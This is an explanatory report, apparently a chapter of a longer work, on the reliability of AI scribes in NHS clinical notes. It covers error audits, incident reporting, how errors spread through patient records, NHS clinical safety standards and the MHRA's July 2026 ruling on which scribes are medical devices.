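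The 31 physicians whose editing figures appeared earlier worked at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital group. In their two-month pilot in 2024, they created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. *Quality of Clinical Notes* does not name the product or its model. The hospital asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days. Most rated fewer, so the audit covered 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the total (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The physicians looked for four types of error and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

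| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but recorded wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The main result was that 94.7% of drafts had no significant errors. The other 19 (5.3%) contained at least one error that scored 4 or 5. The article gives no confidence interval for the 5.3% rate, but a standard calculation gives 3.4% to 8.2%. The true uncertainty is wider, because each physician rated about 11 of their own notes and some may have been stricter than others. If the rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts contained a potentially serious error.

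The audit does not show how many of those errors the physicians corrected before signing. The supplier had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of them (14.9%) unchanged. If the unchanged drafts were as faulty as the rest, about eight of them entered the record with a potentially serious error. The real number may be lower, because physicians have less reason to edit a good draft.

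The physician who had seen the patient judged each draft, typically about four hours after the visit. That physician could recognise a false statement better than an outsider could, but nobody compared the drafts with a recording, so any omission the physician had also forgotten went uncounted. However, physicians were asked about omissions in terms of what they would have written, so some of the 64 may reflect personal taste.

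### Where a significant error begins

The finding that 94.7% of drafts were free from significant errors also depends on the cut-off, which counted only errors scoring 4 or more. Errors that scored 4 included a wrong dose in the plan and a false record of diabetes. Errors that scored 3, and so did not count as significant, included a false statement that a patient was taking methadone and an instruction to increase a dose, contrary to the treatment plan. Lowering the cut-off to 3 would raise the number of significant errors from 23 to 59, and the share of drafts containing one from 5.3% to as much as 15%.

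The standard also changed the results in *One note in three*, where the reviewers were AI models. In a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. Under the strict standard, 31.3% of all 565 notes contained at least one confirmed error. Three commercial scribes had written the notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations, mostly in August 2026. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 of the confirmed errors they were given, so the strict standard does not seem to have produced many false alarms. The errors included physical examinations that two of the scribes recorded after telephone calls.

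That study found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. It also cites a scribe supplier's comparison in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have been too strict, but the gap suggests that an audit like the one at Davis could miss many errors.

An audit of AI notes alone cannot show whether the scribe has made records worse. In another supplier's study, raters found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits, so only the difference of 11 percentage points could be due to the scribe.

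### What the transcript never contained

Even a careful comparison with the transcript would miss some of what a note leaves out. In September 2026, Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh published a review of 27 articles on AI scribes, which Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) describes. They found that scribe notes omit much of the patient's own story, including their values, their worries and the small talk at the start of a visit. Transcripts don't capture gestures, facial expressions or silences, and speech recognition often loses sounds such as "um" and "hmm".

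These losses can affect safety. Suppose the GP asks the woman with swollen ankles whether she gets breathless, and she pauses, looks at her husband and says "not really". A note of "no breathlessness" would match the transcript, but a GP who saw the pause would ask again.

Patients may also say less when they know an AI scribe is in use, particularly about drug use, domestic violence or mental health. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) gives this some support. In its YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, 48% said they would be comfortable with a scribe during a routine health check, but only 23% if they were talking about domestic abuse. The poll measured how people expect to feel, so it cannot show how many would stay silent.

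The review has little evidence on harm. Only 13 of its 27 articles were empirical studies, and Seuren and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. Clinicians who type their own notes also leave out pauses and small talk, and the review lists the comparison with human error as an open question. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* adds that some clinicians do not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. If that is common, a clinician's memory is a poor standard for an audit done weeks later.

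### Errors that patients found

Patients sometimes see a letter or note after the clinician has finished with it, so the mistakes they find are ones the clinician did not correct. Healthwatch England collected 44 stories from the public, several about errors that a professional had missed and a patient then noticed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes some of the cases. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another with a similar name. Another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

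The stories show that such errors get past the check, but they cannot show how often, because people chose whether to respond and those with a complaint had more reason to. At least one respondent found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

### Five reports in twelve months

The MHRA runs the Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients and staff report suspected side effects of medicines and problems with medical devices. The scheme has an online form for software, including AI, and the MHRA uses the reports to press manufacturers to reduce risks. In August 2025 the MHRA urged GPs to report all suspected inaccuracies in AI tools, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. A search of the MHRA's database then found no reports about AI scribes.

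The MHRA told HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, that it had received five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the start of May 2026 (*Regulator ‘missing many AI incidents’*, May 2026). The reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patient consent.

Experts told the journal they would have expected more reports, and blamed a lack of awareness and the effort of filling one in. Some of that effort was avoidable. HSJ searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 scribe suppliers on NHS England's registry and found only three. Users of the other 20 could fill in a separate form, and the MHRA added those suppliers after HSJ asked about them. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, heard similar explanations. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's summary of the evidence, says many clinicians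 did not know the scheme covered AI devices.

Clinicians may also reasonably think they have nothing to report. The MHRA defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected someone's diagnosis or treatment. A GP who corrects a faulty draft has prevented such an event. One GP commented under the Pulse article that he would not report a slip in the first draft of his own notes, and asked why AI should be different. A GP who misses the error does not know there is anything to report. That leaves mainly the errors that someone finds after signing and traces to the scribe.

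Errors in AI-drafted notes are harder to trace because a clinician has approved every note. The Patient Safety Commissioner's *‘Mandatory Yellow Card reporting is essential to prevent harm’* cites earlier findings that staff under-report device problems because they blame human error instead of the equipment's design. A doctor who signs a note with the wrong dose is likely to see it as their own mistake. Suppliers may not report these errors either. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* links their duty to report serious incidents to medical device status, which many scribes lack under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance.

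The five reports that the MHRA received from the whole country are a poor guide to how many errors scribes make. In the same 12 months, the Oxford pilot alone logged 24 edits for hallucinations.

### The NHS's own incident records

Staff can also record a problem on the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE), the NHS's national database of safety incidents in England. Hospital staff usually enter an incident in their trust's own reporting software, which passes it on automatically. Practices without such software use an online form, and patients can record events too. NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service* says staff record more than 2.5 million events a year, and NHS England's analysts search these records for new or under-recognised dangers.

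The Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) service is weakest in general practice, where AI scribes are most common. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* shows that GP practices recorded 4,999 incidents between the service's launch in July 2021 and the end of 2024. Only 982 of England's 6,267 practices (16%) had recorded any. Staff must record deaths and severe harm, but reporting anything else is largely voluntary. The report breaks incidents down by severity and type of organisation, but not by the software involved.

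A report to either the NHS or the MHRA incident database may not reach the other. The Patient Safety Commissioner wrote that plans to send NHS incident reports directly to the MHRA had failed since 2014 because the two databases used different fields. She hoped that LFPSE would solve this.

Changes in reporting can also make care look more dangerous. After the NHS switched to LFPSE from its previous system, the average number of fatal incidents recorded each month rose from 558 to 1,273. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely, and suggests that less accurate coding and a different mix of organisations may partly explain the rise.

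A regulator cannot interpret a count of incident reports without knowing how many notes clinicians signed and what share of the harmful errors were reported. In this invented example, three services each send in five reports.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes signed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful errors | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share reported | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
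| Reports | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Service A is a hundred times safer per note than either of the others. Nobody has published the number of signed notes or the share of errors reported for NHS scribes, so the five Yellow Cards could fit any of these rows.

### Common errors and rare harms

Incident reports are better than audits for discovering rare failures, such as a scribe that confuses two drug names. An audit of 356 notes would almost certainly miss a dangerous error that a scribe made once in 10,000 notes. Ten million notes would contain about 1,000 such errors, and a handful of reports to a national system could be enough to reveal the pattern. Audits are better for measuring common and mostly minor errors, such as the omissions at Davis, which few people would think worth reporting.

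Audits and incident reports can both miss a harm that nobody connects with the note. Suppose the scribe leaves out the ibuprofen that the woman with swollen ankles mentioned, she keeps taking it, and three months later she is admitted to hospital with fluid retention. The hospital doctor would probably blame her heart or her blood pressure tablet. An auditor with a recording might find the omission but would not know about the admission, and the hospital doctor would have no reason to suspect the scribe.

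### The HSSIB investigation

Investigators can trace a case from the consultation to the harm. On 6 August 2026 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into the use of AI scribes in hospitals, according to Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS*. National bodies and others had raised possible safety problems with the scribes. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives three further reasons for the investigation: adoption is speeding up before anyone fully understands the safety implications, national work has concentrated on efficiency, and the routes for reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks.

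The investigators will ask how scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to patient harm, what safety risks they pose, and how people understand accountability for the tools' safety, locally and nationally. They have invited patients, families and staff to describe their experiences, which could uncover unreported cases. Such cases can show how an error got past the check, but people who come forward are not a random sample, so the investigation is unlikely to produce an error rate.

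HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027, but HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* reports that the NHS in the Midlands has already bought Heidi's scribe for 1,239 GP practices and 15 trusts. The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so most of those sites fall outside it.

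## How one mistake spreads through the patient record

Error propagation occurs when a residual error is copied into or used in later documents, codes, decisions or AI outputs. A mistake that a clinician misses in a consultation note can spread widely because the note supplies the text of referral letters, the codes that put patients on screening lists, and the history that the next doctor or AI tool starts from.

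### From a misheard word to a screening list

Suppose the woman with swollen ankles tells her GP "Mum's diabetic", and the speech recognition software transcribes this as "I'm diabetic". The LLM puts type 2 diabetes in the draft's history section and suggests the matching code. The GP, focused on the swelling, approves both. The referral letter repeats the diagnosis, the code adds her to the list for diabetic eye screening, and a year later an AI summary of her record includes diabetes among her long-term conditions. The table shows who could catch the error at each step if the supplier has deleted the audio.

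| Where the error is | Who could catch it | What they can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The GP, if the product displays it | Memory of the conversation |
| Draft note | The GP | Memory, or a transcript with the same error |
| Approved note | The next clinician, or the patient reading it on the NHS App | Earlier records and blood tests, or what the patient knows |
| Diagnostic code | The GP or the practice's coding staff | The note, which agrees with the code, or earlier records and tests |
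| Referral letter | The hospital doctor or the patient | The patient's answers and new tests |
| Screening list | Screening staff, or the patient when the invitation arrives | The GP's code, or what the patient knows |
| Next AI summary | The clinician who asked for it | The note, code and letter, which all agree, or blood tests |

After the GP signs the note, much of the checking consists of comparing one copy of the error with another. A hurried reader who sees diabetes in the note, the code and the letter may treat them as three separate pieces of evidence, although all three come from one misheard word. Only the patient, her test results and the older parts of her record are independent of the error.

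A false diagnosis of diabetes is easier to catch than some errors because a blood test can contradict it. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found invented drug use in a medical letter. No routine test could show that she had never taken the mushrooms, so without a recording she would have only her own account to set against the letter. Omissions spread too. If the note leaves out the ibuprofen, the letter and the next summary probably will as well.

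Patients can catch errors only if they read their records. In Healthwatch England's poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 adults who had had an appointment in the past year did not know of a scribe being used. Some of them will have seen clinicians who had no scribe, but the others had no particular reason to look for a scribe's mistakes.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

A real case followed much the same path, although it began with a hospital document rather than a conversation. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune magazine, describes how a healthy London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, although nobody had ever diagnosed him with diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked through his notes together. He then asked for his full record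 and traced the diagnosis to an entry labelled as generated by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that suggests summaries and codes for documents arriving at a GP practice.

The entry dated from around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention the tonsillitis. It recorded chest pain, breathlessness and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", as well as type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses. It listed the hospital as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City. That looks like placeholder text, so Annie may not have used his letter at all, but Nolan's article gives no technical explanation and does not name the model.

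Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a medical summariser at the practice had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but had then been distracted and saved the original version. He called this a one-off human error and said that a person must review every document before the practice files it. The formula for residual errors treats every noticed error as corrected, but this one still entered the record. Another NHS employee thought such slips were "fairly inevitable" if a tool produces completely inaccurate summaries.

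Anima did not answer Fortune's questions, so the only account of what went wrong comes from the NHS. Earlier, when its tool Annie was summarising patients' appointment requests, Anima had warned users in its *Release notes* (2023) that a summary could contain false information. It told them to always compare the summary with the older version of the report and not to rely on Annie alone for drug doses.

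Nolan presumes that the false summary led to the screening invitation. Nobody has published proof, but such a link is possible. *Diabetic eye screening*, a government page of lessons from incidents, explains that screening services receive a monthly extract of GP data. It describes a patient with diabetes whom the extract missed because the practice had used the wrong codes. A false diabetes code could likewise put a healthy person on the list. The only known harm to the London patient was an evening's worry and an unnecessary invitation. A false record of angina and heart medicines could have done more harm if he had arrived in A&E unconscious.

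### When a model reads a false record

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs 300 invented patient descriptions, each containing one made-up test, sign or condition. One was a blood test called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. A model failed if it elaborated on the made-up detail, for instance by explaining what the test result meant. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%. The researchers then added a line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate. Much of the same team repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025).

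| Model | Elaborated on the false detail | With a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

The newer model did worse without the warning and much better with it. Neither result estimates how often a false diagnosis would spread through an NHS record. A review of such tests, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classes the six-model experiment as unlike real use because the researchers misled the models on purpose. That objection is weaker for a record that already contains errors, since the model receives the same text whether an error was deliberate or accidental. A bigger problem is that serum neurostatin does not exist, so a model with enough medical knowledge can reject it. A model can't reject a false diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in the same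 way, because the condition is real and its name doesn't show whether this patient has it. A warning that helps with invented tests may therefore do little about false diagnoses.

A follow-up in February 2026 used more realistic text. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?* from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where the team works, the researchers took real discharge summaries and added one false recommendation to each, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed gullet. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted false advice in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in discharge notes and about 8.9% when it came from Reddit posts. They were also more likely to accept a claim if the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, and a signed note carries much the same authority.

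Some of the gap may arise because the Reddit posts contained common health myths that a model could have seen debunked. GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of the false statements overall, while some smaller models accepted more than 60%, so the average is a poor guide to any one product. Published accounts differ on the study's size. Dennstädt and the University of Nebraska Medical Center give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

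*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) is the experiment closest to the last row of the chain. It used records of 300 real admissions to a US hospital, all from before LLMs existed. An LLM, Qwen3.8-27B, reworded one passage in a record and then added, as a possibility, a diagnosis that was not in the patient's codes or notes. Other models summarised the stay from versions of the record with and without the added diagnosis.

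The main model tested, Gemma-4-26B, carried the diagnosis into 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and into 16.1% when it seldom does. Across six models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When the diagnosis appeared, it was almost always as a possibility, and at most 0.6% of summaries stated it as confirmed. Overall quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

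A clinician on the team read 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses were unsupported, which makes the percentages less certain. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

The two models with the best accuracy ratings passed on the added diagnosis most often. The instructions were to write only from the notes and to keep any expression of doubt, so a model that followed them well would repeat whatever the notes contained. A model that filtered out doubtful diagnoses would drop some true ones along with the false. Better models may therefore make fewer new errors without removing those already in the notes. The experiment did not test a false diagnosis stated as fact, like the one in London, which a model would probably be even less likely to leave out.

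### Copied notes before AI

Clinicians were spreading errors through patient records long before LLMs. Electronic records let a doctor paste in yesterday's note, or carry it forward automatically, then update it. The clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* all said copying can increase errors, and some admitted that when busy they forgot to update what they had copied. In *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives*, a hospital doctor wrote that "often wrong information is perpetuated" because staff cut and paste.

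People also make mistakes in the administrative steps. Digital Health's *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* (2025) reports that GP practices in England failed to complete some patients' registrations from 2008 onwards, so 5,261 people missed invitations to routine screening. In a Healthwatch England survey reported by Pharmacy Business, 23% of adults had noticed something wrong or missing in their medical records, and 16% of those had found inaccurate information about medicines they had taken. A fair test of scribes would therefore measure whether errors spread further than they did before scribes were introduced.

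Liu and colleagues padded the hospital records with either AI summaries of earlier notes or the same amount of text copied from those notes, then had a model summarise the result. When the added text made up half the record, another LLM rated the accuracy of the final summaries 0.47 points lower, on a scale of 1 to 5, with AI summaries than with copied text. The effect was modest, about half as large as the variation between repeated summaries of the same record. The AI summaries also led to longer final summaries with more claims that the doctor's own summary lacked. They differed from the copied text in content as well as wording, and the wording was not the cause, because copied notes that an LLM had only rephrased did no detectable harm to most measures.

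Software can find copies of a pasted sentence because they match word for word. An LLM usually rewrites what it reads, so a repeated error can look like a second doctor's independent observation. No experiment has measured this difference.

### How far the errors travel

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of notes keep an error after approval, each faulty note feeds three later documents, and a reader stops a quarter of the copies. For 100 notes:

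Contaminated documents = 100 × 0.02 × 3 × (1 − 0.25) = 4.5

If each of those 4.5 documents fed three more, and readers again stopped a quarter, the next round would add about ten. Readers would have to stop more than two thirds of the copies for each round to be smaller than the last. Real chains probably end sooner, because some documents, such as screening lists, aren't used to write three more. The example shows why the GP's check matters more than later ones. Correcting the error before signing prevents 2.25 contaminated documents on average, whereas a hospital doctor who corrects it in one letter removes only one, unless they also tell the practice.

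Researchers have measured some of this in live records. The UC Davis physicians counted errors in drafts from their own clinics, and patients' reports prove that some errors remain after approval. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) studied copying by humans in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*. They analysed 60,127 notes from a US intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022, checked 180 by hand for accuracy and examined the errors related to copying. Liu and colleagues' percentages come from errors they planted, and no published study appears to have followed AI errors from signed notes into codes, letters and screening lists. Estimates of how many later NHS documents repeat an error from AI text, and how many of those copies a reader catches, are therefore guesses.

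### Labels and recordings

Some scribes now read the patient's record before they draft, so an old error can enter a new note without anyone asking for a summary. In *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology*, Khozam, chief pharmacy information officer at two NHS trusts in Essex, argues that every AI output should carry a tag showing what generated it, when, and from what information. If a fault came to light, a trust could use the tags to find every affected record. The London case supports her argument, since the patient used the label on the diabetes entry in his record to find its source.

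A label on the note is less useful if it is not also attached to the code and the letter. Screening staff who receive a bare diabetes code cannot tell whether a doctor typed it or a program suggested it. Labels also do not distinguish true statements from false ones, and if most notes have one, clinicians will probably stop noticing them. They are most useful for tracing an error that someone has already found.

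Keeping the audio would let people settle what was said, but many patients would not want a permanent recording of their consultation. Anima (2025) states that it keeps no audio from its scribe, in line with practices' preference. Keeping only the transcript protects privacy better, but it would not have helped the woman with swollen ankles, because her transcript also reads "I'm diabetic". A practice could instead keep the audio until the patient has had time to read the note and any letter, then delete it. If the referral letter takes three weeks to arrive, a few days would not be long enough.

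## What NHS safety rules require

In safety work, a control is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as keeping the audio until a patient has read the letter. NHS rules require suppliers and the organisations that use their products to list the ways a system could harm patients and choose a control for each. For AI scribes, regulators, buyers and suppliers all name the clinician's check as a control. NHS England's guidance on scribes sets no minimum for the share of errors that check must catch.

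### Two standards and two sets of documents

NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that two national standards apply, DCB0129 to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt their products. Both cover products that are not medical devices.

Under each standard, the organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways a system could harm patients and gives the rating and control for each. It also writes a clinical safety case, which argues with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A clinical safety officer leads the work. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* specifies that the officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and enough training in clinical risk management. The monitoring row in the table follows NHS England's guidance on scribes.

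| | Supplier (DCB0129) | Trust or practice (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Senior registered clinician | Senior registered clinician |
| Hazard log | How the product could harm patients | How it could harm patients in this setting |
| Safety case | Why the product is safe to release | Why it is safe to use here |
| Monitoring | Reports on the product's performance | The organisation's own audits and incident reports |

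A buyer must do more than file the supplier's documents. *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice*, advice from Londonwide LMCs, the committees that represent GPs, tells practices to read these documents, reassess the risks and write their own hazard log.

Following these rules is a lot of work for a practice with a handful of doctors. Surrey and Sussex LMCs consider it unrealistic for every practice to appoint a safety officer, and suggest that integrated care boards fund a trained GP to do the job for several practices. In north-east London, practices can pay £100 to use an outside company that collects their hazard logs and can warn them of additional risks, according to North East London ICB's *AI Scribes for Primary Care*. Sharing this work makes sense because a scribe that confuses two drug names will probably do so in more than one practice. However, practices that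 start from the same log may all miss the same hazards.

In its ambient scribing guidance, NHS England promised template hazard logs and safety cases for early 2026, but in July its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* still listed them as future support.

### A wrong dose in the hazard log

Suppose the GP lowers the dose of the tablet that made the woman's ankles swell, from 10 mg to 5 mg. The draft note records 10 mg, the GP approves the note, and a colleague who renews the prescription puts her back on the higher dose. The invented entry below, including its ratings, shows how a practice might log the hazard.

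| Part of the entry | Wrong drug dose in an approved note |
|---|---|
| Causes | The software mishears a number, or the LLM copies an old dose from the record |
| Possible harm | A clinician prescribes from the note, and the patient takes too much or too little |
| Severity | Major |
| Likelihood without controls | Medium |
| Controls | Clinician reviews the output; staff training |
| Likelihood with controls | Low |
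| Decision | Acceptable |

The fall from "medium" to "low" is really a claim about the detection rate. If "low" means a tenth as often as "medium", and training works only by improving the review, clinicians have to catch 90% of the wrong doses. The general formula is:

Reduction in errors = 1 ÷ (1 − detection rate)

Suppose 50 of 10,000 drafts contain a wrong dose. If doctors detected 90% of these errors, 5 would remain in the approved notes. In Biro and colleagues' experiment with replies to patients, the detection rate was about one third, which would leave about 33. The log entry would look the same in both cases. Doctors may find wrong doses easier or harder to spot than the errors in that experiment, but the practice has no detection rate of its own to put in the log.

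Published material describes the check in similar terms. Kafico's *Heidi Scribe Patient Information Guide* (2025) lists this safeguard: "Clinicians review all transcriptions, providing a safety layer to correct potential errors." It gives no detection rate. A patient guide is much less detailed than a hazard log, so the internal documents may include a rate. Outsiders can seldom find out whether they do, and even buyers can struggle. HSSIB heard that some suppliers of hospital prescribing software would not share safety documents before the buyer signed a contract, citing confidentiality or intellectual property.

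The two standards also make it possible to count one check twice. A supplier may rate a hazard as low because clinicians will review the note. A practice may then lower that rating further because its clinicians review notes, although this is the same review the supplier already counted.

The scribe company Tortus took a more cautious approach, applying principles from DCB0129 to rate the harm its errors could do. It assumed the worst case, in which the clinician does not review or correct the note, so the ratings do not depend on how well clinicians check notes, which has not been measured. However, the company describes errors as "exceedingly rare", which is hard to reconcile with its own experiment on GPT-4, where an improved prompt still produced 10 major omissions in 25 notes.

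A practice or supplier can also look for stronger controls. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk. Manufacturers should first try to remove a hazard through design, then add other protection, and only then warn the user. A banner telling the GP to check the draft is a warning, so it ranks last. A stronger control might compare each dose in the note with the prescription the GP issued that day and stop the GP from saving the note until they had resolved any difference.

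### What suppliers certify about themselves

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are the NHS's baseline requirements for digital products. They cover clinical safety, ease of use and data exchange with other systems, among other things. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that a shorter form came into use on 6 April. Suppliers' safety officers no longer need to have taken NHS Digital's training course, but under the safety standards they should still be trained.

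NHS England also asks companies on its registry of scribe suppliers to certify that they have a completed DTAC, evidence of benefit in the relevant NHS setting, safeguards against misuse and registration of their product as at least a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of the products, so it can confirm that a supplier has submitted a safety case without judging whether the argument is sound.

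Staff may overestimate what a product's place on an official list means. HSSIB found that people assumed any product on a separate NHS purchasing framework for clinical software was good or safe, although suppliers on that framework also assess themselves.

NHS England expects suppliers to report on matters such as availability and response times after launch. It tells trusts and practices to audit the accuracy of notes and to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the supplier. Unless trusts and practices keep the drafts, they cannot tell from these audits what share of the errors clinicians caught. NHS England also limits pilots to four months and does not exempt them from the standards.

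Incident reports do not give that figure either. Tandem Health (2026), a scribe supplier, advises clinicians that a minor error they correct before saving is not an incident, so most successful checks go uncounted. Edit counts have the weakness described earlier, as Heidi acknowledges.

### Where the MHRA draws the line

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA explained, with nine examples, which scribes are medical devices. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer sets the intended purpose through the product's labelling, instructions and advertising.

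| Not a medical device | Medical device |
|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | Summarises, with optional "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments |
| Summarises the consultation | Only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" |
| Sorts facts from the consultation into lists, such as current medicines | Saves transcripts and orders tests without a clinician's input |
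| Suggests codes for conditions mentioned aloud | Analyses dictation and test results and suggests diagnoses |
| Drafts letters and discharge summaries, including facts from the record | |

A clinician reviews the output in all five examples of products that are not medical devices. Review alone does not keep a product outside the device rules, because clinicians also review the suggested diagnoses in two of the four device examples. None of the nine examples covers a scribe that saves its notes without review but orders nothing, so it is unclear whether such a product is a device.

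The MHRA argues that a document can help someone reach a diagnosis without having diagnosis as its purpose. Software that displays a medical text is not a medical device, and the MHRA takes the same view of software that summarises a meeting between specialists or a GP consultation. It calls hallucination a well-known behaviour of generative AI and expects manufacturers to design against it, but an unintended output does not in itself give a product a new purpose. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help a manufacturer that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

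One feature of a product can make it a medical device even if another does not. In the earlier example, the transcript wrongly read "I'm diabetic". A scribe that then suggests the code for diabetes is matching a term in the transcript, so this feature does not make it a device, even though the code is wrong. A scribe would be a device if it suggested heart failure because the patient had mentioned swollen ankles and breathlessness.

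Software that provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or that its maker claims can support a clinician in diagnosing, belongs in Class IIa and needs certification by an outside body. A supplier that adds suggested diagnoses to a plain scribe could therefore go from facing no device rules to needing outside certification. The supplier then has a reason to present the feature as administrative, which the MHRA's stance on disclaimers is meant to prevent.

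Misuse by a user does not in itself change the manufacturer's intended purpose. A GP who asks a general chatbot for possible diagnoses therefore does not turn it into a medical device, even though the GP is using it as clinical decision support.

### Objections to the ruling

The ruling departed from NHS England's earlier guidance, part of which the MHRA and CQC had helped to write. NHS England had advised that a product that only transcribes is probably not a device, because a qualified user can easily verify a transcript. It said that summarising with generative AI probably did make a product a device, and that anything that made the output harder for the user to verify might do so too. Unlike a test based on the manufacturer's intentions, the earlier advice therefore took account of how hard the output was to check.

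The Royal College of Physicians objected that scribes do not only transcribe but also select what is important enough to include, which makes them "inference machines". It argued that when a summary informs a diagnosis or treatment, it is hard to claim that the software is not supporting the decision. An omission such as the missing ibuprofen supports this argument, because it can change the next doctor's decision even though nobody chose to withhold the fact.

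The College also warned that similar products could face different rules because their makers market them differently. The MHRA's own examples confirm this, since one device and one non-device have exactly the same functions and differ only in their makers' claims. But this is largely a criticism of the law. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a device by its purpose, so the MHRA could not have removed the problem through guidance alone.

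The BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argued that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Experts also raised lossy compression, in which the software discards sound it treats as unnecessary before transcribing the rest. Comparing the note with the transcript would not reveal this loss, just as it would not reveal a misheard word.

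The ruling removed less protection than these objections might suggest, because manufacturers generally declare Class I status themselves. The old requirement did not mean that an outside body had tested a scribe's accuracy or measured how many errors clinicians caught. The main loss is the legal duties that device status brings after launch, including monitoring the product and reporting serious incidents. Trusts must now secure similar commitments by contract. In the July letter, NHS England tells boards to obtain rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. The letter keeps the supplier registry open but does not address whether suppliers still need Class I registration to join.

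### Whether trusts can do the checking

Since a plain scribe now falls outside the device rules, more depends on the trust's own assessment. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 investigation of hospital prescribing software, is the best recent evidence on how well trusts can make such assessments. It describes the rules as they stood up to April 2026. It draws heavily on interviews, so it cannot show what proportion of trusts struggle. It did not examine scribes, but trusts must apply the same safety standard to both kinds of software.

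The report describes the case of Felicity, a four-year-old who received ten times the intended dose of a drug that reduces blood clotting, on five occasions over one weekend. A scan then showed a new bleed in her brain. Her hospital trust had adapted its adult prescribing software for children without clearly understanding the hazards this introduced.

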